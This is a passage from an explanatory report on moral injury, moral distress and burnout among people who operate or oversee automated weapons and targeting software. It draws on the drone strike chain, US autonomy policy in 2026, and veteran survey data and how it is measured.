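# Moral injury in people who operate automated systems that kill or destroy

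## Who the operators are and what they decide

Operators of automated systems are the people whose action or approval puts a decision to kill or destroy into effect. They include drone pilots who release missiles and officers who approve targets that software has recommended. Overseers watch an automated system and can approve, correct or stop it. One person may be both an operator and an overseer. Researchers study whether such work causes moral injury, meaning lasting guilt, shame, anger or loss of trust after an event that violated a person's deep moral beliefs.

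Most of the evidence comes from soldiers and from content moderators, who review violent and abusive material for online platforms. Hardly anyone has measured the effects on people who oversee AI, so claims about them are mostly inferences from other jobs. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025), a US Navy officer's article on autonomous weapons, describes the research on the people who will use these weapons as sparse.

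### One strike, from surveillance to damage assessment

US forces divide an attack on a short-notice target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Command arrangements vary between wars, but those for a Reaper, the US Air Force's armed, remotely piloted aircraft, usually work roughly as follows.

During the first three steps, the crew find a person, vehicle or building, establish where it is and keep it in view, sometimes for days, with one aircraft relieving another. The pilot flies from a ground station that may be on another continent. The sensor operator sits beside the pilot and steers the camera. Image analysts at another site watch the same video and type what they see into a chat channel, for example that there are three adults, one perhaps with a rifle, and a child by the wall. An intelligence coordinator passes messages between the analysts and the crew.

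A commander with the authority to approve the attack makes the targeting decision. Staff estimate how far the blast will reach and who is likely to be within that range. A military lawyer advises on whether the target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage, and whether the rules of engagement allow the strike. If troops on the ground have asked for the strike, a controller working with them must also clear the aircraft to fire.

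The pilot then releases the missile, and the sensor operator holds a laser on the aim point while the missile flies. The flight can take tens of seconds, and for much of that time the sensor operator can still steer the missile into open ground by moving the laser. After impact, the crew stay and, with the analysts, work out what the missile destroyed, count the dead, and report to the commander, who may order a second strike.

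Contractors maintain the aircraft, handle take-off and landing and, in some units, analyse video. In the armed forces, only military crew release weapons.

Pilots, sensor operators and commanders are clearly operators. Analysts and lawyers are harder to classify because they neither fire weapons nor formally approve strikes. But a commander may base approval on an analyst's report of "no children visible", and a lawyer's objection will often stop a strike. It makes sense to count analysts and lawyers as operators wherever a strike cannot go ahead without their agreement.

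### What the jobs share

Drone crews, prison staff who carry out executions, content moderators, and engineers who shut down AI systems all carry out decisions that an institution has authorised. They cannot undo what they have done, and they know only part of the case.

Some of these jobs involve more irreversible decisions than others. Nobody can undo a missile strike or an execution. A platform can usually restore a deleted post, but a moderator who overlooks a threat may not get another chance to act on it. An engineer can restart an AI system after a shutdown unless every copy has been deleted.

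Operators' partial knowledge affects how much they are to blame. Devitt (2022), writing on responsibility in military human-AI teams, holds that people are morally blameworthy for a harm only if they know the situation, are able to intervene, and have real autonomy over the decision. People whom others have misinformed or only partly informed are not to blame unless they kept themselves ignorant. By that standard, many operators would be at least partly free of blame for a wrongful strike, because a sensor operator, for example, sees the courtyard of a house but not the informant's report that put the house on the target list.

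An operator who is blameless may still feel to blame. Devitt worries that militaries may "cook" their good apples by placing conscientious people inside state-authorised systems that nudge or coerce them into going along with an algorithmic assessment. Among the possible results, she lists detachment, moral injury, and becoming a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over.

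### Decision support and the three loops

Automation enters the sequence well before any weapon fires, through decision support, which is software that ranks, recommends or restricts options while a person formally decides. Devitt divides the mental work that AI could take over in targeting into perceiving, remembering, understanding, imagining and reasoning, and attaches a human duty to each. If software labels an object in an image, someone has to verify the label or trust it. If it combines thermal imagery, location and past movements into a theory of who is meeting in a building and why, someone has to know when such theories tend to be wrong. If it reasons through several steps, someone has to audit them. Devitt objects that an operator in battle often cannot question the output critically, and is then not informed enough to be responsible, whatever the formal arrangement.

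Many such tools already exist. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, surveyed officials on ten of more than 300 Pentagon AI projects, among them tools that identify targets and support tactical decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample and some were at an early stage, but the uncertainty about monitoring matters for overseers because continuous monitoring is their job.

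An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. People commonly describe the human's role in terms of a "loop" of decisions, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) matches the loop terms to US policy categories. The examples below come from Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

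| Everyday term | US policy category | What the person does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous weapon | Selects the target, or a specific group of targets, before the attack | Anduril's Altius drone, as the company's chief executive described its use in 2023 |
| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | Watches, and can halt an attack | The same Altius, as Anduril has marketed it |
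| Out of the loop | Autonomous weapon | Activates the weapon and takes no further part | Arguably Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that detects and attacks radar emitters |

The Altius appears twice because its category depends on how a military chooses to run it as well as on what it can do. Selecting a target "group" also leaves considerable room for interpretation. In Just Security's example, a commander approves a drone swarm's attack on a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks in the area. If they do, and one of them hits something unlawful, it is also unclear what the commander approved, and nobody will have looked at what the drone struck, even though a human was in the loop.

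### Directive 3000.09 and the changes of 2026

The categories come from the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. Its central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase has no formal definition. In 2016, US diplomats at the United Nations defended the vagueness by saying that the right level varies with the circumstances.

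Writers disagree about how much the directive requires. Alexander reads it as keeping humans in or on the loop for now, with room for change. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. This second reading is safer, and CSIS's analysis of the 2012 text, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, supports it. The phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy, and a body that wanted to build an autonomous weapon had to pass a demanding senior review or qualify for an exemption. Human Rights Watch (2023) also observed that the directive does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones extensively.

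On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the defense secretary 90 days, until about 3 September, to update the existing rules and required a review every year after that. In a letter to the secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked what would protect servicemembers if a hurried revision weakened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgement. He also stressed that these rules currently require weapons that people can shut off.

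By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a revised directive. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because Congress could be told of a change without the text being published. The law requires the secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of a change, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has continued planning for autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported a target date of 1 October 2027 for the new command to begin operating. The milestones she lists do not include a revised directive.

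In April 2026 Pentagon officials quietly approved a new edition of the doctrine on how US forces choose targets. Bloomberg reporters saw it, and their account, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes its description of current practice, in which a human initiates actions, and of future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements can both be true, since the passage about AI concerns the future. If such systems come into use, many of today's operators will oversee attacks instead of starting them, and their moral choice will be whether to stop one.

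### Where companies come in

The companies that supply the software make choices about what the person at the screen will do. Anduril advertises teams of drones commanded by a single human operator, a ratio that affects how long that operator can look at any one target. Companies also supply contractors, as in the Reaper sequence, and employ reviewers. For *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) recruited 166 content moderators in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines through contractors that served a major technology company. When work is outsourced this way, the company whose products create the need for it may not be the one that looks after the workers.

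The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, shows how far a supplier can influence the chain and how a government may respond. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to bar defense contractors from working with it, according to a Congressional Research Service briefing. A US appeals court has since upheld the blacklisting, according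 to a headline beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

The June memorandum turned the government's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system on which US personnel depend. It also makes commanders and agency heads accountable for ensuring that AI is used lawfully. A supplier's refusal is one of the few things that could keep a decision from reaching an operator, and the policy is meant to take that power away from suppliers.

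### Post-traumatic stress disorder

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a psychiatric diagnosis that, under the American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5, requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. The person may have lived through the event, witnessed it in person, or had "repeated or extreme exposure to aversive details" of such events. Exposure to those details through electronic media or pictures counts only if it is part of the person's work. Gauthier and colleagues apply this criterion to moderators, and drone crews and image analysts who watch deaths on a screen would presumably qualify too. The symptoms must last more than a month, cause distress or impairment, and come from four groups: intrusions such as flashbacks and nightmares, avoidance of reminders, lasting negative changes in thought and mood, and heightened arousal, such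 as a strong startle response. Most people who go through a potentially traumatic event never develop the disorder; Gauthier and colleagues cite an estimate that 4 percent do. Many surveys use a questionnaire with a cut-off score, which yields "probable PTSD" rather than a clinician's diagnosis. Guilt and shame can be among the symptoms, but the diagnosis does not depend on whether the patient caused the harm or believed it was wrong.

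### The question

An operator can have a serious moral injury without having PTSD, so a low rate of PTSD in a drone squadron does not establish how much the work harms its members. Automation makes this harm harder to assess. If software finds the target and a supervised weapon attacks it, the pilot may bear less of a moral burden than before. The burden may also have shifted to an analyst, a commander or an engineer whom no researcher has surveyed, or the pilot may still bear it in a form that the usual questionnaires miss.

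## Moral injury: definition, measurement and frequency

Jonathan Shay, an American psychiatrist, introduced the phrase "moral injury" in his 1994 book *Achilles in Vietnam*. He had treated Vietnam veterans whose lasting guilt, shame and anger did not fit the usual picture of PTSD. Shay later defined moral injury as the lasting harm people suffer when someone with legitimate authority over them betrays what is right in a high-stakes situation (Hawkins, 2026, *Moral Injury in Elite Sport*). A crime committed by a stranger does not meet this definition, because the stranger had no authority over the victim.

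In 2009 the psychologist Brett Litz and his co-authors proposed a wider definition that covers the lasting effects of perpetrating, failing to prevent, witnessing or learning about "acts that transgress deeply held moral beliefs and expectations", so the injured person may also be the one who did wrong. They called such experiences potentially morally injurious events. The word "potentially" matters because many people go through one without lasting harm.

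Suppose a commander orders a strike on a house knowing that the intelligence is out of date, and the sensor operator finds out a week later. Under Shay's definition, her injury would come from the commander's betrayal, and she would probably feel anger and distrust. Under the 2009 definition, it could also come from her own part in the killing, and she would then be likely to feel guilt. An image analyst who only watched the strike could be injured too. Researchers now generally accept all of these as routes to moral injury.

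### From an event to an injury

The 2009 paper also proposed a model of how a transgression causes lasting harm. According to VanderWeele, Wortham and colleagues (2025), in *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder*, the model draws on social-cognitive theories of PTSD, which deal with events that people cannot reconcile with their previous assumptions about themselves and the world. For example, a sensor operator might guide a missile onto a house and, when the smoke clears, see a child's body in the yard.

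She believes that decent people do not kill children and that she is a decent person. What she has just done conflicts with those beliefs. Psychologists call this conflict dissonance, and she will try to resolve it by explaining the event to herself. If she concludes that the analysts miscounted and that she could not have known, the death is still terrible, but she need not change her view of her own character. If she decides instead that she is the sort of person who kills children, she is blaming the death on a permanent flaw in herself that affects everything else she does.

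An explanation of that kind brings shame as well as guilt. Guilt is about an act and often moves people to confess or make amends, while shame is about the whole person and tends to make people hide. So she stops seeing friends, and she says nothing to her husband because she expects him to be disgusted. In the model, this withdrawal does much to prolong the harm, because she is avoiding people who might have disputed her verdict or forgiven her. Her self-condemnation hardens, and she may develop intrusive memories, numbness or self-destructive habits.

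Hawkins reproduces a later clinical definition by Jeremy Jinkerson that describes a similar process. Unresolved dissonance leads to guilt, shame, and a loss of meaning and trust, and these probably contribute to depression, anxiety, anger, self-harm and isolation. Jinkerson counts someone as a case only if they have guilt and at least two other symptoms. That rule fits the sensor operator well, but it would exclude a soldier whose commander betrayed him and who has nothing to feel guilty about, the case Shay's definition describes.

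The model is plausible, but there is little evidence for its sequence. *Compromised Conscience* (Lentz, Smith-MacDonald and colleagues, 2021), a review of research on police officers, paramedics and firefighters, describes the mechanisms behind moral injury as unknown. Participants in the large surveys were questioned only once, often years after the event, so the results cannot show whether shame made people withdraw or whether isolated people became more ashamed.

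### PTSD, guilt and remorse

The usual distinction is that PTSD centres on fear and moral injury on moral judgement. Someone who startles at every loud noise after a rocket attack may have PTSD without believing that anyone on their own side did wrong. VanderWeele and colleagues add that PTSD always involves re-experiencing the event and avoiding reminders of it, whereas a person with moral injury may do neither. They also argue that PTSD involves an impaired prefrontal cortex while moral injury requires an intact one, since people with certain kinds of frontal damage stop behaving morally. This is weak evidence that the two conditions are separate, because it shows only that people need working moral faculties to suffer morally.

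How much moral injury and PTSD overlap depends partly on which diagnostic manual a clinician uses. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 defines PTSD more narrowly than DSM-5 does, leaving out guilt and shame and keeping mainly to re-experiencing, avoidance and hypervigilance (Burback, Brémault-Phillips and colleagues, 2024, *Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*).

Surveys find a large overlap between moral injury and PTSD. *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury* (Nilsson, Ohlsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.71 between Swedish veterans' PTSD scores and their moral injury scores. Shame predicted a veteran's PTSD score much more strongly than combat exposure did. *The role of measurement in moral injury care* (Griffin, Warner and colleagues, 2026) covers 645 American combat veterans, healthcare workers and first responders who had been through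 a potentially morally injurious event. Thirty-three of them had severe symptoms of moral injury, and only three of these scored in the normal range for both PTSD and depression. A clinic that screened only for those two conditions would have missed those three people. It would have picked up the other thirty, but its staff might not have learned that they were troubled by something they had done or seen others do.

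Ordinary guilt is harder to separate from moral injury because the difference is one of degree. VanderWeele and colleagues count distress as an injury only if it persists, so even severe distress does not qualify if it resolves fairly quickly. Griffin and colleagues point out that moral pain can be useful when it moves someone to repair the harm or speak up, but that at more severe levels it can become chronic and disabling. When remorse helps a person heal, they still think the act was wrong, but they have made what amends they can and have not cut themselves off from other people.

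Many operators would find this difficult because they cannot apologise to the dead, they may never learn the names of the survivors, and secrecy rules may stop them from telling their families what happened. These obstacles may make moral injury more common among operators than among other soldiers, but the general surveys do not test this.

### Two questionnaires

Researchers now mainly use two questionnaires to measure moral injury as an outcome. In both, respondents first report whether they have experienced a potentially morally injurious event. Only respondents who report such an event go on to the questions about symptoms.

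The Moral Injury Outcome Scale (MIOS) has three parts. Respondents first report whether they violated their moral code through action or inaction, saw someone else do so, or were directly affected by someone else's violation. If more than one applies, they rank them, starting with the worst. With the worst event in mind, they then rate 14 statements about the past month from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), for a total score of 0 to 56. Half the statements concern shame, including self-condemnation, and half concern broken trust. Finally, respondents rate how much the event and the symptoms have disrupted areas of their lives such as marriage.

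The Moral Injury and Distress Scale (MIDS) begins with six questions about what the respondent did, failed to do or witnessed, and how much it bothered them. The respondent also describes the event in their own words. Eighteen items about the past month follow, each rated from "not at all" to "extremely". They include "I feel guilty", "I think about how I should have been able to do more" and an item about avoiding help for fear of being misunderstood. The answers to these items add up to a total between 0 and 72, and a total of 27 or more indicates probable moral injury.

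Neither cut-off is based on a clinical interview that is universally accepted as the standard. In *The prevalence of moral distress and moral injury among U.S. veterans* (2025), Litz, Walker and colleagues set their MIOS cut-off statistically, counting veterans as cases if they scored 31 or more, which is one and a half standard deviations above the average. Judging by the group averages they report, that average came from the exposed veterans in their own survey. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 7 percent of people will score that high whatever the questionnaire measures, so the reported rate of moral injury partly reflects the choice of cut-off. However, the veterans above the cut-off were clearly worse off. About 82 percent of them reported serious disruption in at least one area of life, and on average they scored above the usual threshold for probable PTSD.

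Litz and colleagues argue that the MIDS may overcount cases because its developers set the cut-off by reference to PTSD and trauma-related guilt. They also object that the scale has no question about being directly affected by someone else's wrongdoing. An operator whose commander had lied to her would have to report the lie as something she witnessed.

### Why exposure is not injury

For years most studies relied on questionnaires such as the Moral Injury Events Scale, which mainly record whether people have been through morally troubling events. Griffin and colleagues consider these questionnaires a poor way to find people who need care, because most people who report such an event have no serious problems afterwards. Exposure rates also differ between studies that used the Moral Injury Events Scale. Litz (2025), reviewing the field, attributes this to researchers' different rules for deciding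 which answers counted as a yes.

Respondents can also misunderstand the question. Two of Griffin's co-authors read participants' descriptions of their events, accepting 645 and rejecting 279. Some of the rejected descriptions were too vague to judge, and others were about something else, such as "Personal goals that I did not achieve". The check reduced the share of the 1,232 people surveyed who counted as exposed from about three-quarters to about half.

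A headline that half of a profession "suffers from moral injury" often means only that half of its members have seen or done something they thought was wrong.

### How often it happens

Litz and colleagues surveyed 3,002 American veterans online between 2 and 10 November 2023. They drew the sample from a standing panel of randomly selected households and weighted the answers to match the national veteran population. Of these veterans, 44.7 percent reported a potentially morally injurious event, and 13.1 percent of those who did scored at or above the MIOS cut-off for moral injury.

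The rate for all veterans is the exposure rate multiplied by the symptom rate:

0.447 × 0.131 = 0.059, or 5.9 percent.

In a group of 1,000 veterans, 447 would report such an event and about 59 would have moral injury. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4.4 to 7.4 percent. A further 4.1 percent had milder symptoms. (Litz and colleagues call these "moral distress", a term that nurses have long used for something different, the strain of being prevented from doing what they judge to be right.)

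The two factors can change independently, so it would help to consider them separately when judging automation. A new system might reduce the number of people who take part in killing but make the experience worse for those who still do. The overall rate could then stay the same.

| Survey | People surveyed | Exposed | Above cut-off, among the exposed | Above cut-off, everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
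| Litz and colleagues | 3,002 US veterans | 44.7% | 13.1% | 5.9% |
| US survey using the MIDS | 1,232 US combat veterans, healthcare workers and first responders | 47.3% | about 13% | 6.0% |
| Nilsson and colleagues | 1,940 Swedish veterans | 26% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Ariel University | Israeli reservists | 30.4% | 8.4% | about 2.6% |

The MIDS survey, *Prevalence of moral injury in nationally representative samples of combat veterans* (2025), supplied the participants whom Griffin and colleagues later studied. Exposure was almost the same among combat veterans (49.3 percent) and healthcare workers (50.8 percent). The two American surveys agree closely although they used different scales and cut-offs. This is somewhat reassuring, but both drew on the same commercial panel, so they are not fully independent.

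The survey by Litz and colleagues is limited as evidence about military work because participants could report events from any part of their lives, and only a third had ever deployed to a war zone. Deployment made exposure to such events more likely but had no statistically clear link with moral injury. The 5.9 percent is therefore the share of veterans with a moral injury from any cause, and some of those injuries will be unrelated to the armed forces.

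The veterans' own actions mattered more than where they had been. Of the 186 whose worst event was their own act or failure to act, 35 (19 percent) scored as cases, compared with 8 percent of those directly affected by someone else's wrongdoing and 5 percent of witnesses. These percentages are unweighted; weighting raises all three but doesn't change their order. If the pattern holds for automated weapons, which is an inference, the person who releases the missile is at greater risk than the analyst who only watches.

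But the categories depend on how people see their own role in an event. Litz and colleagues give the example of a service member who fails to stop a suicide bombing because a weapon malfunctioned, and who could report it as a personal failure or as something done to them. An overseer who missed a software error would face the same ambiguity.

### The Swedish and Israeli surveys

In spring 2024, Nilsson and colleagues wrote to 6,000 randomly chosen veterans of Swedish missions abroad, and 1,940 (32 percent) replied. Of these, 504 reported a morally challenging situation during deployment. Some described being prevented from helping people. One said that commanders had refused a helicopter for a badly wounded civilian woman. Another said he or she had been ready to rescue a police post under attack, but headquarters forbade it.

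Only eight of the 504 exposed respondents passed the cut-off, which is 1.6 percent of that group and 0.4 percent of everyone who replied, although Nilsson and colleagues give the 1.6 percent as a share of the study sample.

Nilsson and colleagues used a cut-off of 37, taken from an Australian sample, whereas Litz and colleagues used 31. This explains only a little of the gap. In the Swedish data 22 people scored 29 or higher, so even with the American cut-off the rate among the exposed could not have been much above 4 percent. Nilsson and colleagues suggest that strict selection and relatively light combat protected the Swedes. Asking only about deployment probably lowered the rate too, and the worst-off veterans may not have replied.

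The Swedish results on danger are relevant to anyone who works at a distance. PTSD scores rose significantly with combat exposure, while the differences in moral injury scores were not statistically significant. Even so, danger or death seems to have contributed to moral injury. Of the 78 veterans whose traumatic event was also morally challenging, four passed the moral injury cut-off, compared with none of the 125 who had faced a moral challenge but no trauma. With so few cases, this is weak evidence at best. It also does not imply that distant operators are safe from moral injury, because "trauma" here includes witnessing death, which drone crews do on video.

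Gadi Zerach, a clinical psychologist at Ariel University, describes the university's 2026 study of Israeli reservists in an article for the Israeli news site ynet. The participants had served in combat or combat-support roles in the war that began in October 2023. Zerach reports that 30.4 percent had been exposed to a potentially morally injurious event and that 8.4 percent "of them" passed a preliminary threshold for clinically significant symptoms.

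In the original Hebrew, "of them" most naturally refers to the exposed reservists, so the 8.4 percent is probably a share of that group, or about 2.6 percent of all participants (0.304 × 0.084). If Zerach meant 8.4 percent of all participants, the rate among the exposed would be about 28 percent, twice the American figure. This difference is large enough that any citation of the 8.4 percent should include its denominator. Zerach gives no sample size, so the precision of either figure is hard to judge.

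Reservists who felt supported by members of their unit reported less shame, but this support was not significantly linked to loss of trust. This may be because comrades can reassure a soldier that he is not a bad person but cannot restore his trust in a commander who let him down. Zerach cautions that the survey covered a single point in time, so it cannot show that support prevents shame.

### Unclear boundaries

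The definition of moral injury is easy to criticize. Even Domenici, who is sympathetic to the research, writes in *Moral Distress and Moral Injury* that moral injury is "a murky concept" on which there is no consensus. VanderWeele and colleagues cite a review that found 22 different measures in studies of military populations alone. Their own definition would cover a believer who loses faith after an earthquake, although nobody has wronged anyone. Hawkins, a theologian, extends the idea to elite athletes whose quest for success fails. He also reports the objection that such extensions weaken a term meant for what combat does to soldiers.

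Research groups also draw the line between moral injury and milder distress in different places. An operator might barely function for three weeks after a strike and then recover. VanderWeele and colleagues would call this severe distress but not moral injury, because it does not last. If she filled in the MIOS during the second week, however, she could easily score above 31, and Litz and colleagues would count her as a case.

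Defenders of the concept can reply that psychiatric categories often have unclear boundaries. Burback and colleagues describe continuing disputes over which events can cause PTSD and how to classify people who fall just short of the diagnosis, more than forty years after it entered the diagnostic manual. The comparison is fair, and unclear boundaries weaken estimates of how common moral injury is more than they weaken the claim that some people are badly hurt in this way. A rate of moral injury is therefore of little use without the event, scale and cut-off used to produce it. For operators, Shay's definition and the 2009 definition are also safer to use than the broadest ones, because both tie the injury to something a person did, failed to do, saw, learned of or suffered at the hands of others.

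### Whether moral injury is a disorder

Moral injury has no diagnosis of its own. In September 2025 the American Psychiatric Association renamed the "Religious or Spiritual Problem" entry in its diagnostic manual to "Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem", according to *DSM recognizes moral injury, thanks to Human Flourishing Program research* (Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, 2025). The entry covers experiences that disrupt a person's understanding of right and wrong, or their sense that they themselves, other people or institutions are good.

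Some of the publicity overstated the change, including a Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health announcement headlined *‘Moral injury’ officially recognized as mental health condition*. The entry, coded Z65.8, records an additional issue that may be affecting a patient's condition and is not itself a diagnosis, according to *Defining Moral Injury*. A clinician can now record that a drone pilot has a moral problem, but cannot diagnose the pilot with "moral injury disorder".

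Many critics do not want moral injury to be classed as a disorder. If a pilot kills a family because someone put the wrong house on a target list, and then feels horror and anger, the pilot has judged the event correctly. Treating those feelings as symptoms suggests that something is wrong with the pilot. Hawkins cites the medical ethicist Jonathan Cahill and his co-authors, who hold that such emotions are appropriate responses to perceived moral failures and that moral injury is not a disorder in the clinical sense. *Moral orienting systems* cites the researcher Tine Molendijk, who argues that moral emotions are often valid signs that an organisation is failing, and that treating them purely as individual pathology places too much responsibility on the sufferer.

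VanderWeele and colleagues take the worry seriously, but they suggest that "moral injury disorder" might one day describe the extreme cases, in which distress is persistent, seriously impairs a person's life, and is out of proportion to the norms of their culture or religion. Their reason is that some people's moral struggles stop them from working or keeping up relationships, and treatment for PTSD often does not address those struggles. They compare the proposed diagnosis to prolonged grief disorder. Psychiatrists do not regard mourning as an illness, but they do treat people whose mourning has disabled them for an unusually long time. For moral injury, the group would have chaplains work alongside clinicians, so that someone addresses the moral question itself.

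This is a good answer to the objection that care must treat a true belief as an error. A clinician can help someone sleep and speak to their children again without telling them that the strike was acceptable. But the comparison with grief has a weakness, as the group partly concedes, because it is unclear what a proportionate reaction to killing a child by mistake would be, or whether a clinic is the right place to decide.

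The reply also does not refute Molendijk's point about organisations. If several members of one squadron develop moral injuries after similar strikes, treating each of them separately does not change how the squadron chooses its targets. A commander can even present the treatment as proof that the problem is under control.

A low measured rate of moral injury in a unit could mean that its members act well and feel supported, or that they have stopped applying their moral standards to the work. Someone who has done wrong but sees nothing wrong in it will report no violation of their moral code, so they will never reach the questions about symptoms and will be counted as healthy.

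## Moral distress and burnout

An operator who sees a wrong and cannot stop it may suffer from moral distress, and one whose job has worn her out may suffer from burnout. Both can look like moral injury, because people with any of the three may sleep badly, lose patience with their families and think about resigning. But the causes differ, and an employer who confuses the conditions will probably offer the wrong help.

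### Jameton's account of nursing

Andrew Jameton, an American philosopher who taught ethics to nurses, introduced the term "moral distress" in his 1984 book *Nursing Practice*. He had in mind cases like that of a nurse who must keep giving a dying patient painful treatment because a doctor has ordered it. She is sure the treatment should stop, and she is distressed because the hospital's rules and hierarchy make it almost impossible for her to act on that judgement.

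Jameton distinguished moral distress from moral uncertainty, in which a person cannot tell what is right, and from a moral dilemma, in which she sees strong reasons for two courses of action but can take only one. Someone in moral distress has already decided what is right. In 1993 he also separated the frustration people feel when they meet an obstacle from the distress that remains afterwards because they did not act. In 2009, Elizabeth Epstein and Ann Hamric, writing on nursing ethics, proposed a model for others to test in which this residual distress builds up. Distress falls after each episode, but not to its old level, so the next episode starts from a higher point.

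Jameton described moral distress in people who know the right thing to do, but critics have objected that a nurse can be certain and wrong. The doctor may, for example, have seen a test result that she has not. So it is safer to speak of what a person judges to be right, and to treat moral distress as evidence that someone disagreed with a decision, not that the decision was bad.

### Maslach's three dimensions

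Christina Maslach, an American psychologist, began studying burnout among people in caring professions in the 1970s. In 1981 she and Susan Jackson published a questionnaire that is still the best-known measure of burnout. It measures exhaustion, cynicism and a reduced sense of effectiveness. In the original version, the cynicism items covered treating patients or clients as objects, which Maslach and Jackson called depersonalisation. Later versions for other occupations cover detachment from the work in general.

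Maslach and Michael Leiter trace burnout to a mismatch between people and their jobs in workload, control, reward, community, fairness or values. The World Health Organization likewise describes burnout in its ICD-11 manual as the result of chronic workplace stress, and lists it as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition.

No score on Maslach's questionnaire marks the point at which burnout begins, so researchers have devised their own definitions. In 2018, Lisa Rotenstein and colleagues reviewed 182 studies of burnout in doctors and counted at least 142 definitions, with reported rates from 0 to 80.5 percent. Burnout rates, like rates of moral injury, mean little unless the reader knows which definition was used, and this includes the rates for drone crews in the next section.

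### One operator in three versions

Suppose an officer named Nina approves or rejects targets that software has recommended. Every strike needs approval from someone in her post or a superior.

In one version of the case, Nina's cell has been two people short for nine months, and she reviews targets for twelve hours a day. Her decisions are sound, she considers the strikes lawful, and no civilian dies. Still, she wakes up tired, has started calling the targets "tickets", and believes she is no longer any good at the job. She is burnt out, and two more officers and a normal shift would probably help her more than a conversation about guilt.

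In another version, Nina has slept well and has plenty of time. She sees two small bicycles against the wall of a house, concludes that children live there, and asks for a delay. Her commander overrules her and approves the strike himself. The children are away, and only the intended target dies. Nina is relieved, but she is still angry and dreads the next time. This is moral distress, and it doesn't depend on the outcome. Leave would give her rest, but it wouldn't change what happens when she objects. The power to hold a strike until someone outside the chain of command had looked at her reasons would help her more.

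Now suppose that Nina has the time and the authority but misreads the date on an image. She approves a strike on a house that the target left a week earlier, and a family dies. If her guilt and shame last, she has a moral injury. A lighter workload cannot resolve her distress about what she did. She may need treatment, an honest account of the error, and some way of making amends.

| | Burnout | Moral distress | Moral injury |
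| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | Chronic conditions at work | A constraint that stops someone from doing what they judge right | An event that violated deep moral beliefs |
| Does it need a wrongful act? | No | No, only a judgement that something is wrong | Yes, in the person's own eyes |
| Usual course | Builds over months and may ease when the job changes | Starts with the constraint, may fade when it lifts, but can leave a residue | Lasting by definition |
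| Remedy that fits the cause | Staffing, rest, more control over the work | Authority to object and to be heard | Treatment, truth, repair, restored trust |

In real cases, moral distress, moral injury and burnout can overlap. If the children had been at home when the commander overruled Nina, her moral distress could have turned into moral injury within seconds. Burnout can also contribute to the mistake that later injures an officer, because she is more likely to misread a date when she is exhausted. Maslach and Leiter's list of mismatches includes "values", so someone who objects to the work itself can score high on a burnout questionnaire.

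The choice of label has practical consequences. In a widely read 2018 article, the American doctors Simon Talbot and Wendy Dean argued that colleagues diagnosed with burnout were often suffering from moral injury, because the business side of health care kept them from giving patients proper treatment. They objected to yoga and resilience courses as remedies. The problem they described is closer to Jameton's moral distress, since it concerns constraints on the care doctors can give, but their objection to the remedies applies whichever term is used.

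### Missile crews and nuclear plant workers

US nuclear missile crews are a useful test case because they operate some of the most destructive weapons ever built but have never fired one in war. Two officers sit in an underground capsule, usually for 24 hours at a time, and follow checklists in case an order to launch arrives.

In November 2013 the Associated Press reported on an unpublished study of the missile force by RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military. Between December 2012 and February 2013, RAND researchers had held confidential discussions with airmen and given them a questionnaire about how often they felt tired, hopeless or trapped. The airmen answered on a scale from 1 to 7, and an average of 4 or more counted as burnout. Thirteen launch officers averaged 4.4, as did a group of junior guards. One participant told the researchers, "We just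 don't want to get in trouble." The court-martial rate in the missile force in 2011 and 2012 was more than twice that of the Air Force as a whole.

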